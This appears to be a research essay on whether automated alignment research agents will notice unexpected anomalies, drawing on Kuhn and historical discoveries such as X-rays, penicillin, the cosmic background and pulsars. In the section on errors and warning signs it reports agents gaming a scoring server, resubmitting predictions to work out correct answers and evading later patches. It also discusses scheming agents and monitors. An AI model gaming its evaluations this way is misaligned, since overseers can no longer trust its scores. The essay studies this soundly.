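# Will automated alignment researchers notice the anomalies that matter?

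## The question and the five steps of noticing

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and misalignment as a propensity to use them in conflict with those. Researchers train models, test them for behaviour such as deception or flattery, and look for changes in training that reduce it. AI agents now do some of this work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), developers already use AI systems to automate major parts of safety work and oversight inside their companies.

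If agents take over much of alignment research, who will notice the results that nobody was looking for? Some of the field's important findings were accidental, including emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. An accidental discovery starts from an observation someone made while looking for something else, or for nothing in particular, so it needs an observer who is free to notice the unexpected.

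*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the handover might go. Developers first build agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that these agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). They then use the agents to gather evidence about the safety of the next generation, automate a little more each time, and hand over primary responsibility once agents outperform people at every relevant task. Early on, people choose the research directions and judge what the evidence shows overall. Later, the agents invent the metrics and assemble the safety assessments, and the human researchers, like a funding body reading the output of a grant, are badly placed to notice what was left out.

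Bowkis and colleagues mainly worry about research that looks sound but contains errors, which is a slightly different problem from a true observation that nobody follows up. One of their arguments applies to both. In fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, later experiments tend to correct earlier misjudgements. Alignment lacks safe feedback of that kind, because an overlooked behaviour may next appear in a system that a company has already deployed.

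### Training runs, transcripts and research agents

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a program adjusts during a training run. The model first learns patterns from large amounts of text. Later, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, good outcomes earn a reward, and the program adjusts the parameters to make the behavior that led to those outcomes more likely. The overseer is the person responsible for watching a training run or test and deciding whether its results are acceptable. Much of what an overseer sees is curves, such as the average reward or the scores on a few tests run at intervals.

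Each run behind the curves has a transcript, the stored record of what the model wrote, did and received. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists the usual contents: the instructions and messages sent to the model, its responses, and its tool calls, which are requests to run a program or search the web. A transcript may also include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers.

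A research agent is a language model that uses tools to plan experiments, run them and interpret the results over many steps. An automated alignment researcher is a research agent that works on alignment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a team of nine such researchers, all copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a closed workspace, a forum for sharing findings, storage for its code, and a server that scored each idea.

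*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a later team of five agents that work in parallel on one failure, such as sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's stated belief. An agent begins a session by reading a briefing, a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of what the team has tried. It searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and, before running anything, writes up its favourite as a short paper. Another language model reads the code and approves or rejects it. The agent then trains a small target model for about 30 minutes and sends it to a separate evaluator, which returns scores. The agent posts the result on the forum and starts a new session, carrying over only a memory file of what it has tried and how each attempt scored. This continues for up to 48 hours. The paper mentions roughly 150 scored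 methods for a failure, so an agent that works the full two days gets through about fifteen a day.

The agent tries to raise a proxy score, a number that stands in for the real research goal, which here is a model that also behaves well outside the tests. The agents are good at raising the score, and their best methods beat those of experienced human researchers. But noticing something besides the score is a different skill, and success at one is weak evidence of the other.

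### Errors, oddities and warning signs

An anomaly is a result that conflicts with what the investigator's theory, experience or instruments led them to expect. The same result may therefore be an anomaly to a newcomer and routine to someone who has seen it ten times.

Some anomalies are just errors. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which evaluates AI agents on several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), reports a major bug in a scaffold for the TAU-Bench benchmark. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, prompts and feedback loops. The team found the bug only after finishing the evaluations, and dropped that scaffold from its analysis.

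Other anomalies are real but unimportant for safety. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the nine-agent team, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none, although a fixed workflow had seemed reasonable. That finding is useful mainly to people who build such agents.

The same experiment also produced warning signs. On test questions with two possible answers, an agent could submit its predictions, change one, resubmit, and work out the correct answer from whether the scoring server returned a higher or lower score. The agents did this for the questions they were least sure of. None of the researchers had predicted this. It matters for safety because people hope to rely on such a system for research, and it got its score in a way that defeated the purpose of the test.

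Anomalies with different causes can look the same at first. If an agent's score jumped overnight from 0.4 to 0.9, the evaluator might have loaded the wrong file, the method might happen to suit this one dataset, or the agent might be pulling answers off the server. In each case, the overseer would see one dot above the others on a screen. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sorts the material in an agent's log by whether the benchmark, the scaffold or the model produced it. An odd line can come from any of the three, and only someone who traces the cause can tell which. Tracing takes time, and most odd results presumably turn out to have a mundane cause.

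An event can also be both an error and a warning sign. If a scoring server accepts unlimited submissions, the experiment has a flaw, and agents that use the flaw show something about how they behave. An overseer who only closes the gap fixes the error but ignores the warning. Wen and colleagues added patches, and the agents found new ways around them, which is arguably the more informative result.

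### Five steps

For an anomaly to become something people know about, five things have to happen:

1. The system records the event.
2. Someone or something looks at the record.
3. That reader sees the event as odd.
4. Nobody explains it away.
5. Someone follows it up and reports it.

This is a working division for sorting evidence, not an established theory of discovery. Real investigators double back, and the borders between steps blur.

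Automated research probably does best at recording. Human researchers typically publish what worked, whereas Wen and colleagues point out that their agents record every negative result and dead end by default. They also kept the important logs outside the agents' workspaces so that no agent could delete them by accident. However, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* reports that while almost all logs contain a model's inputs and outputs, tool results, file operations and network requests may be missing.

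A full record is also long. In *Transect*, Pilditch and Voudouris (2026) present software for reading such records and try it on an evaluation of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens, or word fragments. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read it all, assuming the usual three-quarters of a word per token. So people read a sample, search for what they already have in mind, or rely on a monitor, which is a program (often a language model) that reads transcripts or activity and flags what looks wrong. Sometimes the design of an experiment hides part of the record from a reader who might have made sense of it. The evaluator that Chen and colleagues built returns only aggregate numbers so that the research agent can't cheat by studying the test. As a result, the agent never sees how the model it trained answered the test questions, however strange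 the answers were.

Even a reviewer who looks at an anomaly will see it as odd only if it differs from what they expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file scheming_test.py, which could reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer may see the file name in the record and not think to check for the problem.

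Two numbers describe how well a reader, human or machine, does at recognition. The miss rate is the share of real anomalies the reader fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases the reader wrongly flags. When anomalies are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds. Suppose 10 transcripts in 10,000 hold a real anomaly, and a monitor has a miss rate of 50 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It will flag 5 real anomalies and about 100 ordinary transcripts. A reviewer who has checked the first thirty flags and found nothing will be inclined to explain away the thirty-first, even if it is real.

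Explaining away means assigning an anomaly to a familiar cause, such as a faulty instrument, without testing that cause. The habit is hard to break because the familiar cause is so often right. Blaming a bug is reasonable once someone has checked for it, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found the TAU-Bench bug by analysing the logs. When agents summarise their own work, an overseer may receive an odd result with a cause already attached. A tidy summary encourages what Bengio and colleagues call automation bias, people's tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny.

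An anomaly that gets this far competes with the agent's assigned task for attention. The briefing that Chen and colleagues give their agents has five parts: a definition of the target failure, the scoring rule, the scored benchmarks with the model's current results, a note that a hidden benchmark will follow, and a list of prohibitions. As they describe it, the briefing includes no request to report anything unexpected. An agent that noticed strange behaviour unrelated to its target could presumably mention it on the forum, but doing so would not improve its leaderboard score, and unless the agent wrote a note, it would not remember the behaviour in its next session. Chen and colleagues themselves name unknown or rare failures as a weakness of the approach, since their agents have nothing to work toward without a benchmark.

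### What happens when the chances multiply

Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Let the chance be 0.9 that the system records an event, 0.5 that anyone looks at the record, 0.7 that the reader sees the event as odd, 0.5 that nobody explains it away, and 0.8 that someone follows it up and reports it. Then the chance of getting through all five is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.126,

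or about 0.13. Roughly seven anomalies in eight go unreported, although no single step does worse than a coin toss.

Improving a weak step raises the result far more than improving one that already works well. Perfect recording would raise it only from 0.126 to 0.14. Perfect recording, recognition and reporting together would raise it to 0.25, because the other two steps would each still succeed only half the time. Making sure that someone looks at every record would raise it to 0.252, even if nothing else changed.

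The product is exact only if each number is conditional on success at every earlier step. The 0.7, for example, would have to be the chance that a reader sees an event as odd, given that the system recorded it and someone looked at it. Experiments usually test one step in isolation instead, and the steps may depend on one another, so the product is only a guide. A striking event may be both more likely to attract a reader and harder to explain away, in which case the true figure is higher. If the events that attract a reader were exactly the ones that don't get explained away, the two 0.5 probabilities would count only once, and the result would be about 0.25. Dependence can also lower the figure, for example when a monitor flags so much that overseers start to dismiss its flags unread.

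If a behaviour turns up in ten runs, and each gives an independent 0.126 chance of a report, the chance of at least one report rises to 1 − 0.874¹⁰, or about 0.74. But independence is doubtful when the readers are AI models. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same weights, training data and training process produce research with correlated uncertainties, so ten papers may be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. They are writing about combining research results, but noticing anomalies is closely analogous. If ten copies of one model overlook a behaviour for the same reason, the chance of a report stays near 0.13.

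## Kuhn on how expectations reveal and hide anomalies

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of how expectations make an event look odd. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientific training hides many surprises from scientists, but that without that training they would notice hardly any.

### Normal science and the stages of a discovery

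Kuhn thought that most research is normal science, in which people solve puzzles within a framework they already accept. He called this framework a paradigm. It includes the accepted theory, the standard instruments and procedures, and the worked examples from which students learn the trade. In his chapter *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn points out that students accept a theory on the authority of teacher and textbook, well before they could judge the evidence. If a researcher fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the researcher, not the theory.

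Normal science doesn't aim at novelty but keeps producing it. Kuhn's chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* explains this by treating a discovery as a process. It begins when a scientist becomes aware of an anomaly, which in normal science means a clash with the paradigm. The scientist then explores the area around the anomaly. The process ends only when scientists have adjusted their theory so that the anomalous result is expected.

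Kuhn's main example is oxygen. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated red oxide of mercury, collected the gas that came off and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance chemists thought burning bodies gave off. Antoine Lavoisier worked with the same gas and by 1777 had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main parts of the atmosphere. Priestley never accepted this. Kuhn thinks it pointless to ask which of them discovered oxygen, or on what day, because a discovery requires someone to recognise both that something exists and what it is. He also thinks Lavoisier had an advantage because Lavoisier already suspected that the phlogiston theory was wrong. In 1772 Lavoisier had left a sealed note with the French Academy recording his belief that burning bodies absorb part of the air.

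Kuhn had worked out much of this in an article for *Science*, also in 1962. According to *Scientific Discovery*, a later defence of his account, the article separated surprises from discoveries that scientists had predicted, such as the neutrino or the missing elements of the periodic table. People who find what they predicted know at once what they have found, and they seldom quarrel over who found it. When the observation comes before the concept, the discovery takes time. *Scientific Discovery* also points out that Kuhn never specifies how correct the concept must be. J.J. Thomson gets the credit for discovering the electron in 1897, although physicists learned of its wave-like properties only around 1927. This makes it hard to say when a discovery ends. The part relevant to noticing anomalies is the beginning, when scientists become aware that something is wrong, and Kuhn turned to psychology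 to explain it.

### The altered playing cards

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe through a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a precisely timed instant. Each student saw five cards, of which between one and four had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second. After each exposure, the student reported everything they had seen. Two correct reports in a row counted as recognition.

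On average the students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and altered cards at 114. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every normal card. They never recognised 10.3 percent of the altered ones, even at a full second.

Most of the errors were confident. Twenty-seven of the 28 students at some point reported an ordinary card in place of an altered one, for example by calling the red six of spades a plain six of spades or a six of hearts. Bruner and Postman called this dominance, because either the shape or the colour determined the answer. Half of the students gave compromise answers for red spades or clubs, and reported a purple card, a rusty black one, or a black one in red light. Sixteen had a period of disruption, when they couldn't make out things they could normally recognise at that speed. One of them was no longer sure what a spade looked like after seeing a red one for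 300 milliseconds.

People recognised altered cards faster once they had seen a few. An altered card shown at the start took 360 milliseconds to recognise. After one altered card, the next took 230, and after two or three it took 84. Practice on normal cards made no significant difference, and an altered card shown after it took 420. These numbers can't average out to 114, so Bruner and Postman presumably calculated that overall figure differently, and the ordering is safer to rely on than the exact values.

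Kuhn retold the experiment as a small model of scientific discovery, and made it a little neater than it was. He wrote that a few people never managed to adjust, but Bruner and Postman counted lasting failures by card, not by person. In six instances a student stuck to a wrong reading for more than 50 exposures, which is practically the whole series. Kuhn also presented the student who said they had forgotten what a spade looks like as one of those who failed in the end. But the student said this partway through the series, and Bruner and Postman don't report how that student finished.

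There is also some doubt about what the delay means. Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist recognising the unexpected. *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* (Horner and Tung, 2011) re-examined the experiment and reported results inconsistent with resistance. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. In any case, resistance isn't the only possible explanation. Someone who glimpses a card has to guess at part of it, and since spades are black in practically every pack, a black spade is the sensible guess.

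### Röntgen's glowing screen

Kuhn's example of an accidental discovery is the X-ray. In November 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays in Würzburg, which are streams of electrons that a high voltage drives through a nearly empty glass tube. He had shielded the tube, but he noticed that a screen some distance away, coated with fluorescent barium platinocyanide, glowed whenever the discharge was running.

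Röntgen found the glow on his fluorescent screen strange only because he knew that the shielding blocked light from the tube and that cathode rays die out within a few centimetres of air, so neither could have reached the screen. A visitor who didn't know this would just have seen a greenish light.

Röntgen broke off his planned work and hardly left the laboratory for seven weeks. He found that whatever caused the glow came from the tube in straight lines and cast shadows. A magnet did not deflect it, which counted against the most obvious familiar cause, cathode rays, because magnets deflect them. Before he announced anything, he was convinced that the cause was something else, with at least some similarity to light. Kuhn won't name a moment of discovery and says only that it happened between 8 November and 28 December 1895.

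Other people had come close to discovering X-rays. Many European laboratories ran cathode ray equipment by the 1890s, and if Röntgen's tube gave off X-rays, some of theirs must have done so for years. At least one other investigator saw the glow and, to his later chagrin, made nothing of it. The English scientist William Crookes found his photographic plates fogged and couldn't explain why. Kuhn describes him as on the track of the discovery, so Crookes had apparently noticed that something was wrong, but Röntgen identified the cause first.

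Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of the day, at first called X-rays an elaborate hoax. His reaction is a little puzzling, because no accepted theory ruled them out. Physicists already knew of infrared and ultraviolet light and could have added another kind of radiation. Kuhn argues that X-rays violated expectations built into laboratory practice. Anyone who sets up a tube in a particular way assumes that only certain things will come out of it. After Röntgen's announcement, laboratories had to shield familiar apparatus with lead and repeat finished work, because earlier experimenters had failed to control for the rays.

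A standard test can hide a new phenomenon in a similar way. Priestley and Lavoisier both measured the "goodness" of air by shaking two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring the gas that remained. From experience, they expected about one volume to remain from ordinary air and more from any other gas. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both men identified it as air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried other proportions. With four times as much nitric oxide, almost no gas remained, so the standard proportions had hidden a gas that was better than air.

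### Testing Kuhn's double claim

Kuhn concludes that firm expectations both hide anomalies and make them detectable. He argues that scientists ordinarily see only what they expect, but that anomalies show up only against the background of a paradigm, and a more precise paradigm makes them easier to detect.

The evidence that expectations hide anomalies is fairly good. The nitric oxide test shows this in a laboratory and the cards show it under controlled conditions, whatever the mechanism turns out to be. The evidence that expectations help people notice anomalies is thinner, partly because Bruner and Postman didn't set out to test it. Their students evidently all knew what playing cards look like. A test would have needed people who had never seen a pack, who would presumably report a red six of spades easily and see nothing odd in it.

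One detail of the experiment does support Kuhn here. Six students complained that the symbols were the wrong way up, while they were still calling black hearts "spades" or red spades "hearts". The symbols for hearts and spades do point in opposite directions, which most card players overlook. These students knew cards well enough for the mismatch to bother them, and four of the six went on to identify the card, while the other two failed to despite noticing the clue.

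Astronomy provides a stronger example. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts about 43 seconds of arc per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, faster than astronomers could explain with Newton's theory. With a less precise theory, nobody would have noticed the discrepancy.

The X-ray story is weaker evidence than it looks. The investigator who saw the glow and didn't pursue it had presumably had much the same training as Röntgen, so precise expectations can't explain the difference between them. Such expectations may be necessary for a discovery, but they are clearly not enough. Kuhn also chose his cases from successful discoveries. To learn how often such expectations lead to a discovery, a historian would have to count the laboratories where people saw a glow or a fogged plate and didn't pursue it, and most of those people left no record.

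Distinguishing precision from confidence removes some of the tension in the double claim. Precise predictions help people notice anomalies. Suppose physicists predict a reading of 10.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the instrument shows 10.5. The reading is five standard deviations out, and everyone can see that something is wrong. If the standard deviation were 1.0, the same reading would be only half a standard deviation out, and nobody would think it unusual.

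An investigator's confidence affects what they do after an odd reading. Suppose an instrument fault produces one odd reading in 50 and a new phenomenon produces one in 100,000. The odds are then 2,000 to 1 in favour of a fault, so it is reasonable to blame the instrument. If the instrument passes a check that catches 99 percent of faults, the odds fall to 20 to 1. If it passes a second, independent check of the same quality, they fall to 0.2 to 1, and a new phenomenon is about 83 percent likely. Röntgen spent much of his seven weeks on checks of roughly this kind. An investigator who blames the instrument without such checks would miss a new phenomenon, however precise the original prediction was.

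### Popper, Lakatos and the ocean of anomalies

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and that scientists should look for such observations. In his 1970 essay *Normal Science and Its Dangers*, he agreed that Kuhn's normal scientist exists, but thought he had been badly taught and pitied him. If Popper is right, a community of critics should find more anomalies than a community of puzzle-solvers, who would prefer not to find any.

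Kuhn argued in *The Response to Crisis* that every theory faces contrary results at all times, and that the puzzles of normal science are those same results seen from another point of view. Scientists who dropped a theory at the first contrary result would soon have none left, and without a theory they could not do research. Popper conceded part of this, since he thought that people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are.

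Kuhn and Popper disagreed less about noticing anomalies than about what to do afterwards. Popper also believed that observation depends on prior expectations. He once began a lecture by telling his students to observe, and they asked what he wanted them to observe. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, his followers considered discovery a topic for historians and psychologists, and only evaluated finished theories. Their advice therefore mainly helps someone who has already found an anomaly.

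Mayo (1996) looks for common ground by recasting normal science as a kind of testing. In Mayo's account, scientists can take the large theory for granted and still put small claims to tests they could fail, such as whether an instrument works or a sample is pure. Röntgen's trial with the magnet fits this well. Mayo thinks the recasting vindicates Kuhn's view of what separates science from other pursuits but counts against his view of scientific revolutions.

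Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who drew on both men, held that scientists work in an ocean of anomalies and are right to ignore most of them. He described research programmes as having a hard core of claims that their members refuse to give up and a protective belt of lesser assumptions that they adjust when results don't fit. One of his examples is William Prout's 1815 proposal that every element's atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight is about 35.5, which Prout's supporters blamed on impure samples. In a sense they were right, because natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes with weights near 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one, which gives an average of 35.5.

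Prout's supporters explained chlorine away, and their guess was nearly correct, so a simple rule against explaining anomalies away would have counted against them. The case also raises a problem for Kuhn, because if anomalies are always plentiful, the presence of one can't be what drives a science to change. Lakatos proposed to judge a programme by whether its adjustments lead to new predictions that come true, and he called a programme that only patches its failures degenerating. His test works best in hindsight, though, since a stagnant programme may recover and he didn't say how long its members should wait before giving up.

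### Anomalies recognised too late to help

In Kuhn's account, scientists notice an anomaly and then look for a better theory. Lightman and Gingerich, in *When Do Anomalies Begin?* (1992), argue that the order is sometimes reversed. Scientists observe a fact that their theory doesn't explain, but they ignore it or accept it as simply how things are. They recognize the fact as an anomaly for the old theory only after someone proposes a new theory with a compelling explanation of it.

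Their clearest case went unrecognised for about 1,400 years. Planets such as Mars occasionally seem to reverse direction against the stars. Ptolemy, who placed the Earth at the centre, explained this by having each planet travel round a small circle, which itself travelled round a larger one. Mars seems to reverse when it reaches the part of the small circle nearest the Earth. Astronomers knew that this always happens when Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky. Nothing in the geometry of Ptolemy's system requires this match, so he set the speeds to produce it. In Copernicus's Sun-centred system the match is unavoidable, because Mars seems to reverse when the Earth overtakes it. Even Copernicus didn't comment on how odd Ptolemy's assumption was. According to Lightman and Gingerich, Gemma Frisius, an astronomer of the next generation, was the first to do so.

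A modern example is the balance between the universe's gravitational energy and its energy of expansion. Measurements available in 1992 put the ratio between them somewhere from 0.1 to 10. In the Big Bang model any imbalance grows with time, so for the ratio to be even this close to 1 now, the two energies must have matched at the start to about one part in 10⁵⁹. The physicist Robert Dicke raised the problem in 1969, but few cosmologists took it seriously until after 1981, when Alan Guth proposed inflation, a very brief burst of rapid expansion that would have produced the balance. Guth still felt he had to include an appendix arguing that the problem was real. Another physicist, Charles Misner, recalled that he hadn't considered it serious before inflation because he couldn't see how to play with the equations.

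Misner's remark suggests that people sometimes set an anomaly aside because they have no idea how to work on it. Lightman and Gingerich also blame the conservatism of science and the difficulty of picking out one peculiar fact among thousands. *Scientific Discovery* describes a case in which researchers overlooked half of the data because they lacked a concept to make sense of it. In 1958 geophysicists mapped long magnetic stripes on the floor of the Pacific, some positive and some negative relative to the Earth's present field. All their early models dealt only with the positive stripes. The negative ones made sense only in 1963, when other researchers combined the idea that new sea floor forms along ocean ridges with the idea that the Earth's field reverses from time to time.

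This challenge to Kuhn has limits. Lightman and Gingerich offer five cases that they chose, and they admit that such anomalies are hard to document because people at the time saw nothing unusual. In several of the cases, somebody noticed the anomaly early and wider agreement came later. Newton found it perplexing that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on. He checked this by comparing pendulums filled with gold, wood, salt and wheat, more than two centuries before Einstein built a theory on that equality. Dicke pointed out the flatness problem twelve years before Guth proposed inflation to explain it.

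Ptolemy's planets are harder for Kuhn's account to explain. The match between the motions of Mars and the Sun violated no expectation, because Ptolemy had built it into his system. More precise predictions would not have exposed it as an anomaly. To notice it, an astronomer would have had to ask why the assumption held, which is a different habit from checking results against it.

### Which anomalies deserve pursuit

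Kuhn thought that a scientist who tried to examine every anomaly would rarely get significant work done. Scientists have also often been right to keep a theory and wait for an anomaly to be explained. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, astronomers predicted only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the Earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics. Newtonian predictions of the speed of sound were also wrong for a long time, until experiments on heat, done for a different purpose, resolved the discrepancy. Physicists were just as patient with the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but explaining it took a new theory of gravity, general relativity. Before these discrepancies were explained, it would have been hard to tell from their size or age which one mattered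 most.

*Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992) classifies people's responses to anomalies on a range from ignoring the data to changing the theory, and the history of science has examples of the whole range. Kuhn asked what makes an anomaly seem worth concerted effort. He doubted that the question has a general answer, but he listed some circumstances that help. The anomaly may call a fundamental principle into question, or delay something of practical importance, as errors in astronomy delayed calendar reform. New techniques may turn an old nuisance into an urgent problem. Or the anomaly may have gone unsolved for a very long time.

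These circumstances describe anomalies that a profession already takes seriously. They are less useful to a single investigator who has just seen something odd and has other work to do. None of them applied, for example, to Röntgen's glowing screen on the evening he first noticed it.

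## Accidental discoveries and the people who missed them

Kuhn's circumstances help a profession choose among old anomalies, but someone who has just seen something odd has to decide more or less alone whether to drop their planned work. Four well-documented cases show how such decisions went. In each, other people had similar evidence and made less of it, so we can compare those who noticed with those who didn't.

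### Fleming's contaminated plate

In the summer of 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, was studying how colonies of staphylococcus, a common cause of infected wounds, vary in appearance. He left some culture plates on his bench and went on holiday. When he returned in September, a mould was growing on one of them, which is routine for an old plate. Unusually, the bacterial colonies near the mould had turned transparent, a sign that the cells were breaking up, while colonies farther away looked normal. By the usual account, he had already discarded the plate when he picked it up again to show a former assistant.

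Fleming had seen bacteria dissolve before. In 1921 he found lysozyme, a substance in tears and mucus that breaks some bacteria open. He also spent a lot of time looking at culture plates for fun. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) describes him streaking them with bacteria of different colours, so that a picture such as a Union Jack appeared as the bacteria grew.

Fleming grew the mould in broth, filtered it out, and found that the liquid alone stopped staphylococci from growing, even after he diluted it several hundred times. This suggested that the mould had not killed the colonies by using up their food. He then tried other moulds, including eight strains of *Penicillium*. Only one strain had the effect, and it looked the same as the original, so the effect wasn't common to moulds in general.

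Several people reported that moulds could act against bacteria before Alexander Fleming did, but none of them turned the effect into a treatment. The physicist John Tyndall described *Penicillium* overcoming bacteria in his test tubes in the 1870s, Ernest Duchesne wrote a medical thesis on the competition between moulds and bacteria in 1897, and André Gratia and Sara Dath reported a mould that dissolved bacteria in the 1920s.

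Fleming recognised the anomaly that led to penicillin, but for more than a decade he followed it up only in part. He used penicillin mainly to keep unwanted bacteria out of his cultures, his assistants failed to purify it, and he never tried it on an infected animal. In 1940 Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's team at Oxford infected eight mice with streptococci and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning, only the four treated mice were still alive.

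### The hiss in the Holmdel antenna

Radio astronomers express noise as the temperature, in kelvin, of an object that would give off that much noise. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories wanted to measure faint radio waves from the halo of gas around our galaxy. According to Physics Today's *…and to Penzias and Wilson for 3 K cosmic background* (1978), they used a 20-foot antenna in Holmdel, New Jersey, that Bell Labs had built for satellite communications and that picked up unusually little radiation from the ground. Because the halo surrounds us, they couldn't point the antenna away from it and subtract that reading, so they had to account for every source of noise.

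With their antenna pointed straight up, Penzias and Wilson measured a noise temperature of 6.7 K. The atmosphere accounted for 2.3 K, and the antenna and the ground for another 0.9 K. The remaining 3.5 K, with an uncertainty of 1.0 K, had no known source.

They spent about a year looking for one. According to the Nobel Prize's *Robert Woodrow Wilson*, they considered causes ranging from radio signals from nearby cities to pigeons nesting in the antenna. They removed the pigeons and cleaned up the droppings, with little effect. The noise was also the same in every direction and season, which made New York, the Sun and the Milky Way unlikely sources.

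Penzias heard the explanation from a colleague, Bernard Burke of MIT. James Peebles, who worked with Robert Dicke at Princeton, had calculated that a hot early universe should have left a faint glow of microwaves. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally ’Round the Cannon* describes how Peebles sent his draft to experts for comment, including Burke. The Princeton group was only 25 miles from Holmdel and was building a receiver to look for the noise that Penzias and Wilson were trying to get rid of.

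NASA's *Big Hiss Missed by Others* lists three near misses. Edward Ohm, who had used the same antenna a few years earlier, found 3.3 K more than he could account for and assumed it came from the antenna. Émile Le Roux in France had reported 3 ± 2 K, and Tigran Shmaonov in the Soviet Union had reported 4 ± 3 K.

These misses happened because the measurements weren't precise enough to demand an explanation, not because the three men lacked imagination. Ohm was right not to announce a discovery. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Prof. Dr. Robert W. Woodrow Wilson* puts his error at about 3 K. If these error figures are standard errors, the three men saw excesses of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.3 standard errors, whereas Penzias and Wilson saw 3.5.

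Averaging the three results, weighted by precision, gives 3.3 K with an error of about 1.5 K, which is 2.3 standard errors from zero if the errors were independent. That would have justified a better measurement, though it was too weak to count as a discovery. As far as anyone knows, nobody combined the results. The Soviet cosmologist Yakov Zeldovich did read Ohm's paper, but he misunderstood it. He saw that Ohm's "sky temperature" matched what the atmosphere should produce and concluded that there was no room for radiation from a hot early universe. But Ohm used the phrase for the atmosphere's contribution alone, and his unexplained 3.3 K was separate from it.

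An even earlier clue came from molecules between the stars. Andrew McKellar used them in 1941 to estimate the temperature of space at about 2.3 K, and in 1948 George Gamow, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted radiation at about 5 K, according to a timeline from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Geraint Lewis points out that McKellar published in a little-read observatory journal and that his paper was first cited a quarter of a century later. The spectroscopist Gerhard Herzberg knew of the figure but thought it had a "very restricted meaning". Jodrell Bank, the British radio observatory, considers it the biggest puzzle that the discovery didn't come ten or fifteen years sooner. A good part of the answer seems to be that the people with measurements and the people with predictions didn't know about each other.

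### Bell Burnell's paper charts

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, was running a radio telescope that she had helped to build. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed it to find quasars, very bright and distant objects whose radio signals twinkle. The telescope produced 96 feet of paper chart a day, and she read it all by eye. The team had decided not to use a computer at first, because they didn't yet know how the telescope behaved and they thought a person could recognise different kinds of signal that would be hard to describe in a program.

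After some weeks, Jocelyn Bell noticed a bit of "scruff" on the chart that looked like neither a twinkling quasar nor man-made interference. She remembered seeing it before, from the same patch of sky. In late November she ran the chart recorder faster to spread the signal out, and found regular pulses about 1.3 seconds apart.

Hewish first thought the pulses must be man-made, a sensible guess because astronomers knew of no star that varied so quickly. But the source appeared about four minutes earlier each day, as stars do and most human activity doesn't. Colleagues picked up the pulses with another telescope, so the receiver wasn't at fault. Lower frequencies arrived slightly later than higher ones, as they would after travelling a long way through the thin gas between stars. The team also considered a signal from another civilisation, but the timing showed no sign that the source was on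 a planet orbiting a star. Just before Christmas, Bell Burnell found a second pulsing source in a different part of the sky, and it seemed very unlikely that two civilisations would signal in the same odd way.

Thomas Gold explained the pulses in 1968 as the beam of a spinning neutron star, the collapsed core of an exploded star. Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky had proposed such stars three decades earlier. Yaqub counts the discovery as serendipitous because the observers didn't know about the prediction.

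At least one person noticed a pulsar earlier. In the summer of 1967 Charles Schisler, a US Air Force sergeant at a missile-warning radar in Alaska, saw a faint signal that returned four minutes earlier each day, and traced it to the Crab Nebula. His work was secret, so he couldn't report the signal, and he described it publicly only in 2007. Bell Burnell has also described a woman visiting an American observatory in the 1950s who looked at the star in the middle of the Crab Nebula and insisted that it was flashing. An astronomer explained this away by telling her that all stars twinkle. The star does flash, about 30 times a second, which a few people can just see.

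### The ozone hole and the satellite software

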